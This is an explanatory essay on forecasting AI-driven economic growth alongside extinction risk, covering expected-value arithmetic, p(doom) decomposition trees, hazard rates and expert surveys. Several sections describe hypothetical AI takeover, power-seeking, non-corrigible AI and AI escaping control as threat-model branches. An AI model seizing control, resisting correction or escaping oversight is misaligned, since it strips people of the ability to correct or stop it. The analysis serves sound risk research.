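# Forecasting and deciding when advanced AI may bring rapid growth and a small chance of human extinction

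## Why rapid growth and possible extinction are hard to put in one forecast

Transformative AI means artificial intelligence that can do nearly all economically valuable work, with effects at least as large as those of the industrial revolution. Forecasts of its effects vary widely. Some economists expect an economic boost like that from electricity or computers. Others, along with many people at AI companies, expect growth several times faster than the historical trend, and some of the same people think the technology could kill everyone. A forecast that includes both possibilities has outcomes ranging from great wealth to human extinction. The usual ways of summarising a forecast work poorly for such a wide range, and the usual decision rules can lead to opposite choices.

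A chart from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, part of the US central bank, shows the difficulty. Wynne and Derr's short June 2025 article, *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, plots US gross domestic product (GDP) per person from 1870 to 2024 and continues the line to 2050 along four paths. The first extends the historical trend of about 1.9% growth a year, which held through two world wars and the Great Depression. The second adds a modest boost from AI of 0.3 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year for a decade. The other two depict a "technological singularity", a point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and the economy starts to change fast and unpredictably. In the benign version, machines come to produce everything and scarcity ends, so the line shoots upwards. In the other, machines turn on people and humanity dies out, so it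 drops to zero.

Wynne and Derr thought the modest boost was the more reasonable scenario. They took its 0.3 points from the bottom of a range estimated by Goldman Sachs economists, which has a median of 1.5 and a top of 3.0. An extra 0.3 points of growth a year for ten years would leave GDP per person about 3% higher than otherwise. Moneywise's *Viral Dallas Fed chart shows 3 possible AI futures* puts the gain at roughly $2,900 per person by 2050. Wynne and Derr saw hardly any evidence so far for giving the two singularity paths "much weight".

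The chart still circulated widely, and it annoyed some readers. In *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug*, the political scientist Richey complained that the extreme lines come from no model or regression and are "simply stories with axes". He is right that Wynne and Derr didn't estimate those lines, and that nobody should read a growth rate off them. But that doesn't mean a better chart would leave them out. A reader who sees only the trend and the modest boost will naturally assume that the chance of any other outcome is zero, though nobody has estimated that chance either.

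The four paths also have no probabilities attached, which is a more serious gap. "Not much weight" could mean one chance in a thousand or one in ten, and the phrase covers both abundance and extinction, even though someone could doubt one more than the other. Two people could agree with Wynne and Derr and still disagree by a factor of a hundred about the chance that everyone dies.

The vertical axis is also a problem, because GDP per person is output divided by population. If everybody dies and production stops, that is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. If machines keep the factories running while people die, output per person climbs as the population shrinks, so the extinction path should rise alongside the benign one for a while, then become undefined when the last person dies. Thornhill, in the *Financial Times* column *Who's right about AI*, summed up the extinction case as "GDP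 goes to zero". Using zero is a sensible way to draw a disaster, but it is a convention, and much of what follows depends on it.

### Scenarios without probabilities, and probabilities without extinction

More recent work still does not put rapid growth and possible extinction in one forecast. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the research institute of the AI company Anthropic, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) modelled modest, substantial and extreme change up to 2030. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP grows by 15% a year. The paper attaches no probabilities to the scenarios and lists catastrophic risks among the forces its framework omits. Both choices are reasonable for a paper meant to compare assumptions, but they mean that nobody can use the scenarios alone to decide whether a gamble on AI is worth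 taking.

The Federal Reserve's chairman, Kevin Warsh, did something similar in November 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Fed Outlines Three Super Intelligence Scenarios for U.S. Jobs and Growth* (2026), he described three paths. In the first, workers and owners of capital share the gains. In the second, growth is high but automation pushes up unemployment. In the third, the investments disappoint and share prices fall. He called these illustrations, not forecasts. Rugaber (2026), in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact*, noted that Warsh dwelt on the downsides more than in earlier speeches. Those downsides were lost jobs and a falling stock market, and none of the three paths ends in extinction.

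Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) collected probabilities for the growth side in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey of economists, AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). The economists gave on average a 14% chance that AI would surpass humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Their median forecast of GDP growth in the late 2040s was 2.5% a year, or 3.5% if such rapid progress occurs. For the main economic questions, respondents also gave a 10th percentile, which they thought the outcome had a 10% chance of falling below, and a 90th percentile, which they thought it had a 10% chance of exceeding. For growth in the late 2040s after rapid progress, the economists' median 10th and 90th percentiles were 1.0% and 7.0%.

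These percentiles don't show extinction risk separately. Someone who puts a 3% chance on extinction can report all three without revealing that belief, because the outcome falls entirely below the 10th percentile. When Karger and colleagues pooled the answers into a single distribution, their chart combined all growth below 0% into one figure, which would include both a mild slump and human extinction. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey for general readers, lists existential risk from AI among the extreme outcomes that some economists raised in their written reasons. It also reports that some respondents with the highest growth forecasts doubted whether US GDP would still be a relevant measure in a radically changed world.

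All this work lacks a complete outcome distribution, which lists every possible outcome with its probability, adding up to 100%. Extinction needs its own entry on that list, with an exact definition of what it covers. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use "existential risk" in the philosopher Toby Ord's wide sense, for anything that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. That includes futures where people survive but remain permanently in a drastically worse condition. Extinction is narrower and means that nobody survives. A depression or a war that kills millions is a lesser catastrophe, because the survivors can rebuild. People use the popular shorthand "p(doom)", a person's probability that AI ends in disaster, for more than one of these meanings. Growiec and Prettner note that it typically refers to human extinction within this century, but the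 2,778 AI researchers in a survey cited by Moneywise gave a median answer of 5% for "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction. A p(doom) estimate is therefore hard to interpret unless the person giving it specifies the event and the date.

### An example with two choices

A small example shows the problem with reducing such a distribution to one number. Suppose a planner who decides for everyone must choose whether to develop transformative AI (Proceed) or not (Hold back). The planner judges the result by consumption after 25 years, with today's consumption set at 1. Ordinary growth of 2% a year, compounded continuously, brings consumption to e^(0.02 × 25) = 1.65. Rapid growth of 10% a year brings it to e^(0.10 × 25) = 12.18.

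| Outcome after 25 years | Consumption (today = 1) | Probability under Proceed | Probability under Hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid growth | 12.18 | 70% | 0% |
| Ordinary growth | 1.65 | 27% | 100% |
| Extinction | 0 | 3% | 0% |

The probabilities are illustrative and aren't anyone's estimate. The 10% growth rate is contested. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, call rates above 10% extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years and think 4–5% is a more reasonable baseline. The "Hold back" option is also simpler than any real policy could be, since it removes all risk and rules out rapid growth from any other source. These caveats matter little here because the point concerns what happens to the 3%.

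The median, the middle value of a distribution, does not reflect the small chance of extinction. When the outcomes of Proceed are ranked from worst to best, the lowest 3% of the probability is extinction, the next 27% is ordinary growth, and the remaining 70% is rapid growth. The halfway point falls within rapid growth, so the median is 12.18. It would be the same if there were no extinction risk, or if the whole 27% for ordinary growth became extinction and the chance of everyone dying rose to 30%. The range from the 10th to the 90th percentile, 1.65 to 12.18, also leaves out extinction.

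The mean, or expected value, does take in every branch. To find it, multiply each outcome by its probability and add up the results. If the planner looks only at the futures in which people survive, the chances of rapid and ordinary growth become 70 in 97 and 27 in 97, and mean consumption is 9.25. This is the forecast conditional on survival. To bring extinction in, the planner needs a number for it, and zero is the obvious candidate, since no people consume nothing. The mean is then

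0.70 × 12.18 + 0.27 × 1.65 + 0.03 × 0 = 8.97.

A 3% chance that every human being dies lowers the mean by 3%, from 9.25 to 8.97. Growth that was 0.12 percentage points a year slower over the 25 years would lower it by the same amount. Wynne and Derr described an AI boost of the same size, 3%, as "not earth shattering".

The mean is also nearly the same whether the disaster is extinction or something less severe. Replacing the extinction branch with a collapse in which everyone survives on a tenth of today's consumption raises the mean only from 8.973 to 8.976. Most people would see an enormous difference between those two futures, because the survivors of a collapse have children and may recover. Consumption is not 8.97 in any of the three branches, so someone who treated the mean as the forecast would be preparing for a world that the forecaster does not expect.

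As a guide to action the mean does worse still. Let the planner choose whatever gives the highest expected consumption. Proceed offers 8.97 and Hold back 1.65, so the planner proceeds, which many people might accept at a 3% risk. Now raise the risk of extinction to *p* and keep rapid and ordinary growth in the same proportion to each other. Expected consumption under Proceed is (1 − *p*) × 9.25, and it equals the 1.65 of Hold back when

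*p* = 1 − 1.65/9.25 ≈ 0.82.

This is the break-even extinction risk, the probability at which going ahead and holding back are equally good. A planner who maximises expected consumption would go ahead at any risk up to about 82%. The short horizon does not explain why this figure is so high. If both growth rates last for 50 years and the planner judges the result then, the break-even risk rises to about 97%, because consumption grows much faster if the planner goes ahead and humanity survives than if the planner holds back.

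Hardly anyone would endorse that choice, and the arithmetic is correct, so the problem must be what the planner is adding up. Counting only consumption assumes that an extra unit is worth as much to people who already have twelve times today's level as it is to people now. It also assumes that staying alive is worth only what a person consumes, so that moving from ordinary growth to extinction loses 1.65 units while moving from ordinary to rapid growth gains 10.53. Economists usually drop both assumptions by using utility, a number for how good an outcome is for the people in it, which need not rise in proportion to consumption. Expected utility is the probability-weighted average of those numbers, and expected consumption is the special case in which utility equals consumption. The choice of utility function can reverse the advice. Growiec and Prettner, using one they consider realistically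 risk-averse, find that a planner who cannot eliminate the extinction risk may prefer not to develop transformative AI at all.

How much the probabilities matter depends on how the planner values the outcomes. A planner whose break-even risk is 82% would proceed whether the chance of extinction is 3% or 30%. If a more defensible valuation puts the break-even risk at a few per cent, the decision depends on which estimate is right and on how the planner combines the estimates of people who disagree. An average or median forecast that already includes the extinction scenario is no use here, because the probability of extinction cannot be recovered from it. The planner has to keep that scenario separate from the start, estimate its probability, and decide how bad extinction would be before choosing a rule for weighing it against the growth.

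## Listing the outcomes and splitting them into branches

Before estimating the chance of extinction, a forecaster has to settle what counts as the event, by what date, and compared with what. The event is the hardest to define, because the forecaster must decide whether to include permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but AI systems hold all the power. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, split the risk of such an outcome by 2070 into six steps and multiplied their probabilities. He gave 95% to the last step, that disempowering humanity would amount to an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023) reports that a group of superforecasters gave the same step 40%. Putting their 40% into his calculation cuts his overall answer from 5.1% to 2.2%, even though the predictions about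 what AI systems will do stay the same. Carlsmith regards this step as largely a question of ethics. Someone who thinks AI systems would make something good of the future will be less troubled by losing control of it.

The planner does better to give disempowerment its own branch and judge how bad it is later, when valuing the outcomes. Economic output could keep rising after people lost control or died out, so growth on the survival side has to mean growth in what people consume.

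Forecasters sometimes also ask about the death of a tenth of humanity. That would be about 800 million people, more than any war has killed, but humanity would survive. The outcome therefore belongs on the survival side, as a separate branch if it is likely enough to matter. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* suggests that AI might be more likely than other dangers to go from mass death to extinction because it could deliberately hunt down survivors.

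The end date of a forecast matters as much. Carlsmith's superforecasters put the chance of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at 1%. They also gave a 6% chance of catastrophe from out-of-control artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as capable as people across the board) by 2200 if AGI exists by 2070. They thought AGI by 2070 was 40% likely, so the chance of both is 2.4%, more than double the figure for 2070. The Forecasting Research Institute brought worried and sceptical forecasters together, and its *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the two groups disagreed less about longer horizons. Some of the apparent disagreement about whether AI will cause a disaster is therefore probably disagreement about when it would happen.

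Some extinction risk would remain even if nobody built transformative AI. According to Growiec and Prettner, users of the prediction site Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% in March 2026, and AI accounted for about 3 percentage points of that. The other 2 points are the baseline risk. The running example gives Hold back no extinction risk, so the 3% under Proceed has to be the extra risk from going ahead.

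With the event, the date and the baseline fixed, the planner can write the outcome distribution as a mixture:

outcome distribution = *p* × (extinction) + (1 − *p*) × *G*

Here *p* is the probability of extinction by the chosen date, and *G* is the distribution of growth conditional on survival. In the running example, *p* is 3%, and *G* gives rapid growth a 70-in-97 chance and ordinary growth a 27-in-97 chance. This way, we no longer have to make up a growth rate for extinction. If disempowerment has its own probability *d*, the formula gains a third term and *G* gets the weight 1 − *p* − *d*.

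*G* may itself be too spread out to average. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) models AI research that speeds itself up, with improvements arriving at random times. In some versions, capability has a chance of becoming infinite before any given date. Even a tiny chance of this makes the expected capability at that date infinite. The infinity shouldn't be taken literally, but it is a reason to also report the fastest-growing futures separately.

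### A tree with four forks

The formula does not explain where *p* comes from. In the April 2026 version of their paper, Growiec and Prettner build it from four conditional probabilities:

- *p1*: transformative AI arrives within the chosen period.
- *p2*: given that it arrives, AI takes over, so that it makes the most important decisions and people can no longer interfere.
- *p3*: given a takeover, the AI is misaligned, meaning that its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start.
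- *p4*: given a takeover by an AI that starts out aligned, it is not "corrigible", meaning that it fails to correct its goals when they later turn out to be wrong.

Doom, by which they mean extinction or permanent disempowerment, can come from misalignment at the start or from the later failure:

p(doom) = *p1p2p3* + *p1p2*(1 − *p3*)*p4*

Suppose all four probabilities are 0.5. Transformative AI then arrives and takes over in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of cases. In half of those, or 12.5% of all cases, the AI is misaligned at once. Half of the other 12.5% go wrong later, which adds 6.25%. The total chance of a takeover that goes badly is 18.75%. The remaining 81.25% consists of a 50% chance that transformative AI never arrives, a 25% chance that it arrives but doesn't take over, and a 6.25% chance of a takeover that goes well.

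Growiec and Prettner think people would get explosive growth only from an AI takeover that goes well, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. They assume growth of 1.75% a year without a takeover and expect 20–30% a year after one, which is roughly the rate at which computing power has grown. They also think transformative AI would raise growth somewhat even if people stayed in charge, but they don't give that branch a separate rate.

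The table includes five of their scenarios, and the other branches are calculated from the same four numbers. The names are theirs, and "ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence.

| Scenario | *p1*, *p2*, *p3*, *p4* | p(doom) | No transformative AI | Transformative AI, no takeover | Takeover that goes well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing Ever Changes | 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.4% | 80% | 18% | 1.6% |
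| Grok Will Know Better | 1, 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 15.2% | 0% | 20% | 64.8% |
| Radically Agnostic | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 18.75% | 50% | 25% | 6.25% |
| Machines of Loving Grace | 1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.5 | 19.5% | 0% | 70% | 10.5% |
| Aligned ASI Possible | 0.7, 0.9, 0.4, 0.6 | 47.9% | 30% | 7% | 15.1% |

"Grok Will Know Better" has a slightly lower p(doom) than "Radically Agnostic" and ten times the chance of a boom. If a tree has certain arrival and takeover, an 18.75% probability of misalignment and nothing going wrong later, its p(doom) is exactly the same as that of a tree with four probabilities of 0.5, but its chance of a boom is 81.25%. If growth after a takeover is 25% a year, average growth among the surviving futures is 25% a year in the first tree and about 3.5% in the second. Two people who both report a p(doom) of 19% may therefore have very different economic futures in mind.

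Growiec and Prettner made up the branch values to roughly reproduce the p(doom) figures of well-known people, and they warn readers not to attribute these branch values to those people. As far as they know, nobody has asked experts for these four probabilities. The table shows how the branch values combine into p(doom), but it isn't evidence of how likely any branch is.

The shape of the tree is also open to dispute. It has no branch for extinction without a takeover, and Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that this leaves out accidents and deliberate misuse by people, so the full risk would be higher. It also rules out explosive growth while people remain in charge. If an economy under human control could grow by 10% a year, as in the rapid branch of the running example, much of the probability of rapid growth would move to a branch with no takeover risk, and growth would be less closely tied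 to extinction.

### Why growth and extinction should be forecast together

In this tree, extinction and explosive growth both require transformative AI to arrive and take over, so raising *p1* or *p2* makes both more likely. Raising *p3* or *p4* makes extinction more likely and explosive growth less likely. People who are more confident that transformative AI is coming will therefore tend to give both outcomes higher probabilities, while people who think it is harder to align will give extinction a higher probability and explosive growth a lower one.

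This causes trouble when one group forecasts growth, another forecasts extinction, and a planner multiplies the results. In the tree with four 0.5s, for example, economists who have never considered extinction might see a 25% chance of an AI takeover and forecast explosive growth in all of those cases. AI risk specialists put the chance of extinction at 18.75%. The planner multiplies 25% by the 81.25% chance of avoiding extinction and gets a 20.3% chance of explosive growth that people survive, but the correct figure is 6.25%.

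The multiplication is wrong because it treats survival as equally likely with and without a takeover. In this tree, humanity always survives if there is no takeover, but only a quarter of the time if there is one. Learning that humanity survived would therefore lower the probability of a takeover from 25% to 7.7%. A forecast of growth conditional on survival has to use the lower probability, so it differs from a forecast made without considering extinction.

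The error is small when the risk of extinction is small. In the running example, suppose extinction comes only from the AI transition that can bring rapid growth. The transition then has a 73% probability, and about one in 24 transitions ends in extinction. Multiplying 73% by the overall 97% chance of survival gives 70.8%, close to the correct 70%.

Even when the risk is low, separate forecasts of growth and extinction can mislead a planner who is comparing policies. For example, a rule that halves the chance of the transition and changes nothing else would cut extinction risk from 3% to 1.5% and the chance of rapid growth from 70% to 35%. A planner who updates only one of the two forecasts would see either the lost growth or the added safety, but not both.

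### Risk that comes once, every year, or with every advance

The four forks give little information about timing. Growiec and Prettner describe several ways a takeover could end badly, some much faster than others. An AI that doesn't care about people could kill them at once by taking the resources they live on. One that values only some of what people need might do no harm for decades, until a new technology lets it stop supplying the rest, such as fresh water or oxygen. In a third case, the side effects of growth build up, from pollution to the risk of a war or an engineered pathogen. They call sudden catastrophes "decisive" and gradual ones "accumulative", terms they borrow from Kasirzadeh.

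A one-off risk is over once people have come through it. If the 3% in the running example is the chance that the arrival of transformative AI goes fatally wrong, it is still 3% after 50 years or 500. A continuing risk needs a hazard rate, the chance per month or year that the catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Adding up the hazard rate over a period gives the cumulative hazard *H*, and the probability of catastrophe within the period is

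1 − exp(−*H*).

A hazard of 1% a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard of *H* = 0.12 and an extinction probability of 1 − exp(−0.12), or about 11%. The probability is slightly below 12% because each month's hazard applies only if people have survived the earlier months. Over 25 years, the same monthly hazard gives *H* = 3 and a probability of about 95%.

The 3% risk over 25 years is equivalent to a constant hazard of about 0.12% a year. At that rate, the cumulative risk reaches 11.5% after a century. If the hazard never fell, extinction would eventually be certain, and would take about 820 years on average. A forecast that stops at 25 years cannot distinguish this future from one in which all the danger falls in the first year, although the two differ greatly in value.

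The hazard rate may also rise as the economy grows. In one version that Growiec and Prettner study, AI runs the economy, does nothing to reduce the danger, and the hazard rate equals a constant *ε* times the logarithm of consumption. If consumption starts at 1 and grows at a rate *g*, its logarithm after *t* years is *gt*, so the hazard rate is *εgt* and the cumulative hazard is *εgt*²/2.

Faster growth raises the risk of extinction by any given date. With *ε* set at 0.001 for illustration, the chance of extinction within 25 years is 3.1% if the economy grows by 10% a year and 0.6% if it grows by 2%. But the slower economy takes 125 years to reach the consumption that the faster one reaches in 25, and its cumulative risk by then is 14.5%, because it remains at each level of danger for five times as long. Whether faster growth looks riskier or safer here therefore depends on whether the planner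 compares the two economies at the same date or at the same level of consumption.

Other risks may come with each advance in capability. For example, each new generation of AI could have some chance of escaping control. If that chance is 0.3% per generation, the total risk over ten generations is about 3%, whether they take five years or fifty.

If each improvement in AI carries the same small risk of extinction, the monthly risk rises as improvements arrive faster. In the model of Li and colleagues, they arrive faster as capability rises. With one set of illustrative numbers, where each improvement adds 10% to capability, the first 20 take about nine months on average and the next 20 about four. Li and colleagues do not model extinction, but if each improvement carried a 0.1% risk of it, each batch of 20 would add about 2%, and the monthly risk would more than double from the first batch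 to the second.

The effect of a pause in AI development depends on where the danger comes from. If it comes from having powerful AI systems in use, the danger continues for as long as those systems keep running, even if development stops. If it comes from each advance, a pause postpones the risk, and reduces it only if people use the time to make the next advance safer. A ceiling of "1% risk" is unclear unless people specify whether it applies to each year, each advance or the whole future.

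### Do long chains of steps make the risk look too small?

Well-known critics say that splitting a forecast into conditional steps can make an outcome look too unlikely. In 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican presidential nomination, gave each a 50% chance, and arrived at about 2%. After Trump had cleared four of them, Silver's method implied a 25% chance of clearing the last two, while prediction markets put it at 74%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI risk, called this the "multiple-stage fallacy". He argued that people don't update enough on the assumption that the earlier steps happened, overlook other routes to the same outcome, and avoid extreme probabilities, so a long enough list of steps can make almost anything look unlikely.

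Carlsmith's estimate is the main test case for AI. His six steps, each conditional on the ones before, were:

- It becomes feasible to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power works (65%).
- There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
- Safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to use (40%).
- Some systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage (65%).
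- This grows until AI has permanently disempowered nearly everyone (40%).
- That is an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product is about 5%. In 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, argued that Carlsmith's 5% estimate mostly reflected the method. Someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain will put each step near 50%, which pushes the combined probability of *n* steps towards 1 in 2ⁿ. That is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three, with 5% in between. Using his own numbers, Soares got 77% from a three-step version and 69% when he quickly filled in all six steps, so the longer list lowered his estimate by eight points even though he was on guard against the problem.

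Multiplying the probabilities is valid, because the probability that several things all happen is always the probability of the first, times that of the second given the first, and so on. Any error has to be in the numbers people put in or in routes they left out. Carlsmith replied that some claims do need many things to go a certain way, such as the claim that you will be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery. Treating such a claim as a single step would hide how much it assumes. He also offered a three-step version that again comes to about 5%, but he had deliberately made the versions agree, so their agreement is weak evidence that the number of steps doesn't matter.

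The superforecasters provide a better check, because they also estimated the whole chain. Their overall figure was 1%, but multiplying their median answers for the six steps gives only about 0.2%. Soares would predict this fivefold gap, but some of it may come from using medians, because the product of a group's median answers need not equal the median of its members' products. Correcting the whole gap would still leave the superforecasters far below Soares, so most of their disagreement is about AI.

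The same trick can make survival look unlikely. Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares and Yudkowsky also work, gives the example of someone who splits the next century into single years and assigns a modest-sounding 99% chance of surviving superintelligent AI in each, which implies a 63% chance that it kills everyone. In the dialogue *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy*, one character claims that humanity is doomed because dozens of things must all go right on the first try, and the other asks whether he is committing the fallacy he complains about elsewhere. Soares himself sketched a chain in which survival requires enough time (50%), an easy technical problem (75%) and a competent research culture (60%), giving a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith objected that people might survive even if not all three conditions hold.

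Soares advised writing out both kinds of chain, one for catastrophe and one for survival, and trying to reconcile them. Carlsmith suggested looking for whatever causes several steps to succeed or fail together and making that a step of its own. He conceded that his own fifth step might need this treatment, since if AI does a trillion dollars of damage, it may well be able to do far more.

Growiec and Prettner's tree has the same weakness at its last two forks. Suppose alignment is either easy, with a 10% chance of failure at each fork, or hard, with a 90% chance, and that the two are equally likely. The chance of misalignment at the start is still 50%. But if the AI turns out aligned, the problem was probably easy, so the chance of a later failure drops from 50% to 18%, and p(doom) falls from 18.75% to 14.75%. The common cause lowers the risk here because either failure is enough for doom.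 If doom required both, the same common cause would raise the chance of both failures after a takeover from 25% to 41%. Long chains bias an estimate downwards only when every step has to go wrong, so the correction depends on whether doom requires every failure or just one.

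## Estimating how likely extinction and rapid growth are

Researchers have mostly asked people directly how likely extinction and rapid growth are, the two outcomes that matter most, rather than asking about the forks of a tree like Growiec and Prettner's. Estimates of the chance of extinction rest on judgement alone because human extinction has never happened. Estimates of growth can draw on economic history, but they too can differ tenfold.

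### Surveys and tournaments on extinction

The survey of 2,778 AI researchers mentioned earlier took place in autumn 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the team contacted people who had published at six leading venues, and that about 15% took part. Each respondent to the extinction questions saw one of three wordings, chosen at random. The first asked how likely "future AI advances" were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The second added "within the next 100 years". The third asked about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control advanced AI.

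The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 subject experts. Participants estimated dozens of risks, read each other's reasoning and had incentives to argue well. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that four months of these exchanges hardly changed either group's estimates. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates.

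The participants may have had too many topics to engage properly with AI. To test this, the institute ran the collaboration between worried and sceptical forecasters mentioned earlier, which is described in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. Its 22 participants each spent 20 to 80 hours on it over two months, learning to summarise the other side's arguments to that side's satisfaction. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments.

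*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a more recent and much smaller survey, of the audience at a Harvard event, which adapted a question from the researchers' survey.

| Who answered | Event | By when | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI advances | No date | 5% |
| AI researchers | The same | Within 100 years | 5% |
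| AI researchers | The same, from inability to control AI | No date | 10% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Subject experts in the tournament | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 3% |
| College graduates | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 2% |
| Sceptics, after the collaboration | Existential catastrophe from AI | 2100 | 0.12% |
| Concerned group, after the collaboration | Existential catastrophe from AI | 2100 | 20% |
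| Harvard audience, before the event | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI | No date | 40–60% |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different events. The researchers' 5% includes disempowerment and has no deadline, so it should exceed an estimate of extinction by 2100. But the superforecasters and subject experts answered the same question and differed eightfold. Forecasters with strong records don't always give low estimates either. Samotsvety, a group of such forecasters, put the chance of misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, assuming no earlier catastrophe.

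The researchers' answers were inconsistent as a group. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment, so the probability of those outcomes from loss of control can't be higher than their probability from AI advances overall. But the median estimate for the question about losing control was twice the median for the basic question. Each researcher saw only one wording, so no individual gave contradictory answers. Naming a mechanism may have made the outcome easier to imagine. Adding a 100-year deadline to the basic question left the median unchanged and lowered the mean only from 16.2% to 14.4%.

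The means are about two to three times the medians because a minority gave very high answers. For the two wordings used in both years, the medians were also 5% and 10% in 2022. Over the same period, the forecast date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2060 to 2047. If researchers based their estimates of extinction risk on when such AI would arrive, this 13-year change should have affected those estimates.

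The mean answer at the Harvard event was 50.5%, which mainly shows how much the result depends on who attends. People who go to an event on AI risk are likely to be more worried about it than those who don't. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* mentions this self-selection, along with changes to the question and more than two years of AI progress. Given these differences, the gap between 5% and 50% is not evidence of a trend.

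Choosing respondents by expertise is difficult too. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99%, with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. Its survey found that many AI experts knew little about core ideas in AI safety. Grace and colleagues found higher estimates among people who had thought more about AI risk, but those people may have thought about it more because they were already worried. Knowledge of the technology doesn't settle whose estimates to trust either. Growiec and Prettner report figures of about 10–25% from the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, whose companies continue to develop it.

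### How the format changes a small probability

College graduates who were asked for a percentage gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause. In a follow-up survey, the institute showed them examples of low-probability events and asked for odds instead. Their median fell to about 1 in 15 million, a drop by a factor of 750,000. Grace and colleagues describe an almost millionfold gap in the answers about AI too.

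Because the follow-up introduced the examples and the odds together, it can't show which affected the answers more. Someone who writes 5% may mean only "unlikely, but possible", since probabilities under 1% are awkward to express as percentages. A list of rare events gives people a sense of how small a probability can be, but it may also lead them to assume that extinction is similarly rare, so the lower answer isn't necessarily better. The experiment does show that many people had no settled probability for the survey to measure.

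Experts may be less susceptible to this effect. An employee of the institute, commenting on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, was surprised by its size but thought it probably mattered less in the tournament, because the experts mostly already had views and the superforecasters were used to probabilities. That is plausible, but giving experts both formats would test it better.

Researchers' answers do shift with smaller changes in format. When Grace and colleagues asked them to divide 100% among possible long-run effects of human-level AI, from extremely good to extremely bad, the mean for extremely bad outcomes "(e.g. human extinction)" was 9%. The direct questions produced means between 14.4% and 19.4%. If anything, the 9% should have been higher than those means, because the question told people to assume that such AI would exist and covered other terrible outcomes besides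 extinction. People may have given lower numbers because they had to leave room for the good outcomes. The median was 5%, the same as for two of the three direct questions.

Rounding distorts small probabilities. If a survey accepts only whole percentages, the superforecasters' 0.38% becomes zero, or 1% if the survey doesn't accept zero, which is nearly triple their estimate. Broad answer bands can distort estimates more. If the lowest band runs from 0 to 20% and the analyst uses its midpoint, an estimate of 0.1% is counted as 10% in the average.

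People may describe both 0.1% and 1 in 15 million as "almost zero". With 8 billion people alive, a 0.1% chance of extinction means 8 million expected deaths, while 1 in 15 million means about 530. Evidence that is 30 times as likely if AI is going to cause extinction as it is otherwise would raise a 0.1% estimate to about 2.9%, close to the figure in the running example, but would raise 1 in 15 million only to 1 in 500,000. No evidence can raise an estimate of exactly zero, because Bayes' rule multiplies the existing odds by the strength of the evidence.

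### Why nobody can score the extinction forecast

Forecasters normally show their skill by collecting a record of scores. A common one, the Brier score, is the square of the gap between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who believes the probability is *p* and reports *q* expects a penalty of

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*².

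This is smallest when *q* = *p*, so the forecaster does best by reporting honestly. For extinction, the first term drops out, because nobody remains to impose the penalty or suffer it. That leaves (1 − *p*)*q*², which is smallest at *q* = 0, so a forecaster who cares only about the score should report zero, even if they think extinction is likely. A prediction market has the same problem, since a contract that pays a dollar after everyone has died is worth nothing to its buyer.

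Survival would also be weak evidence about who was right. The sceptics in the collaboration gave a 99.88% chance that humanity would reach 2100 without a catastrophe, and the concerned group gave 80%. That outcome would therefore favour the sceptics by about five to four, after a wait of more than 70 years. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the field as one with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". Researchers have tried several ways to get around these problems.

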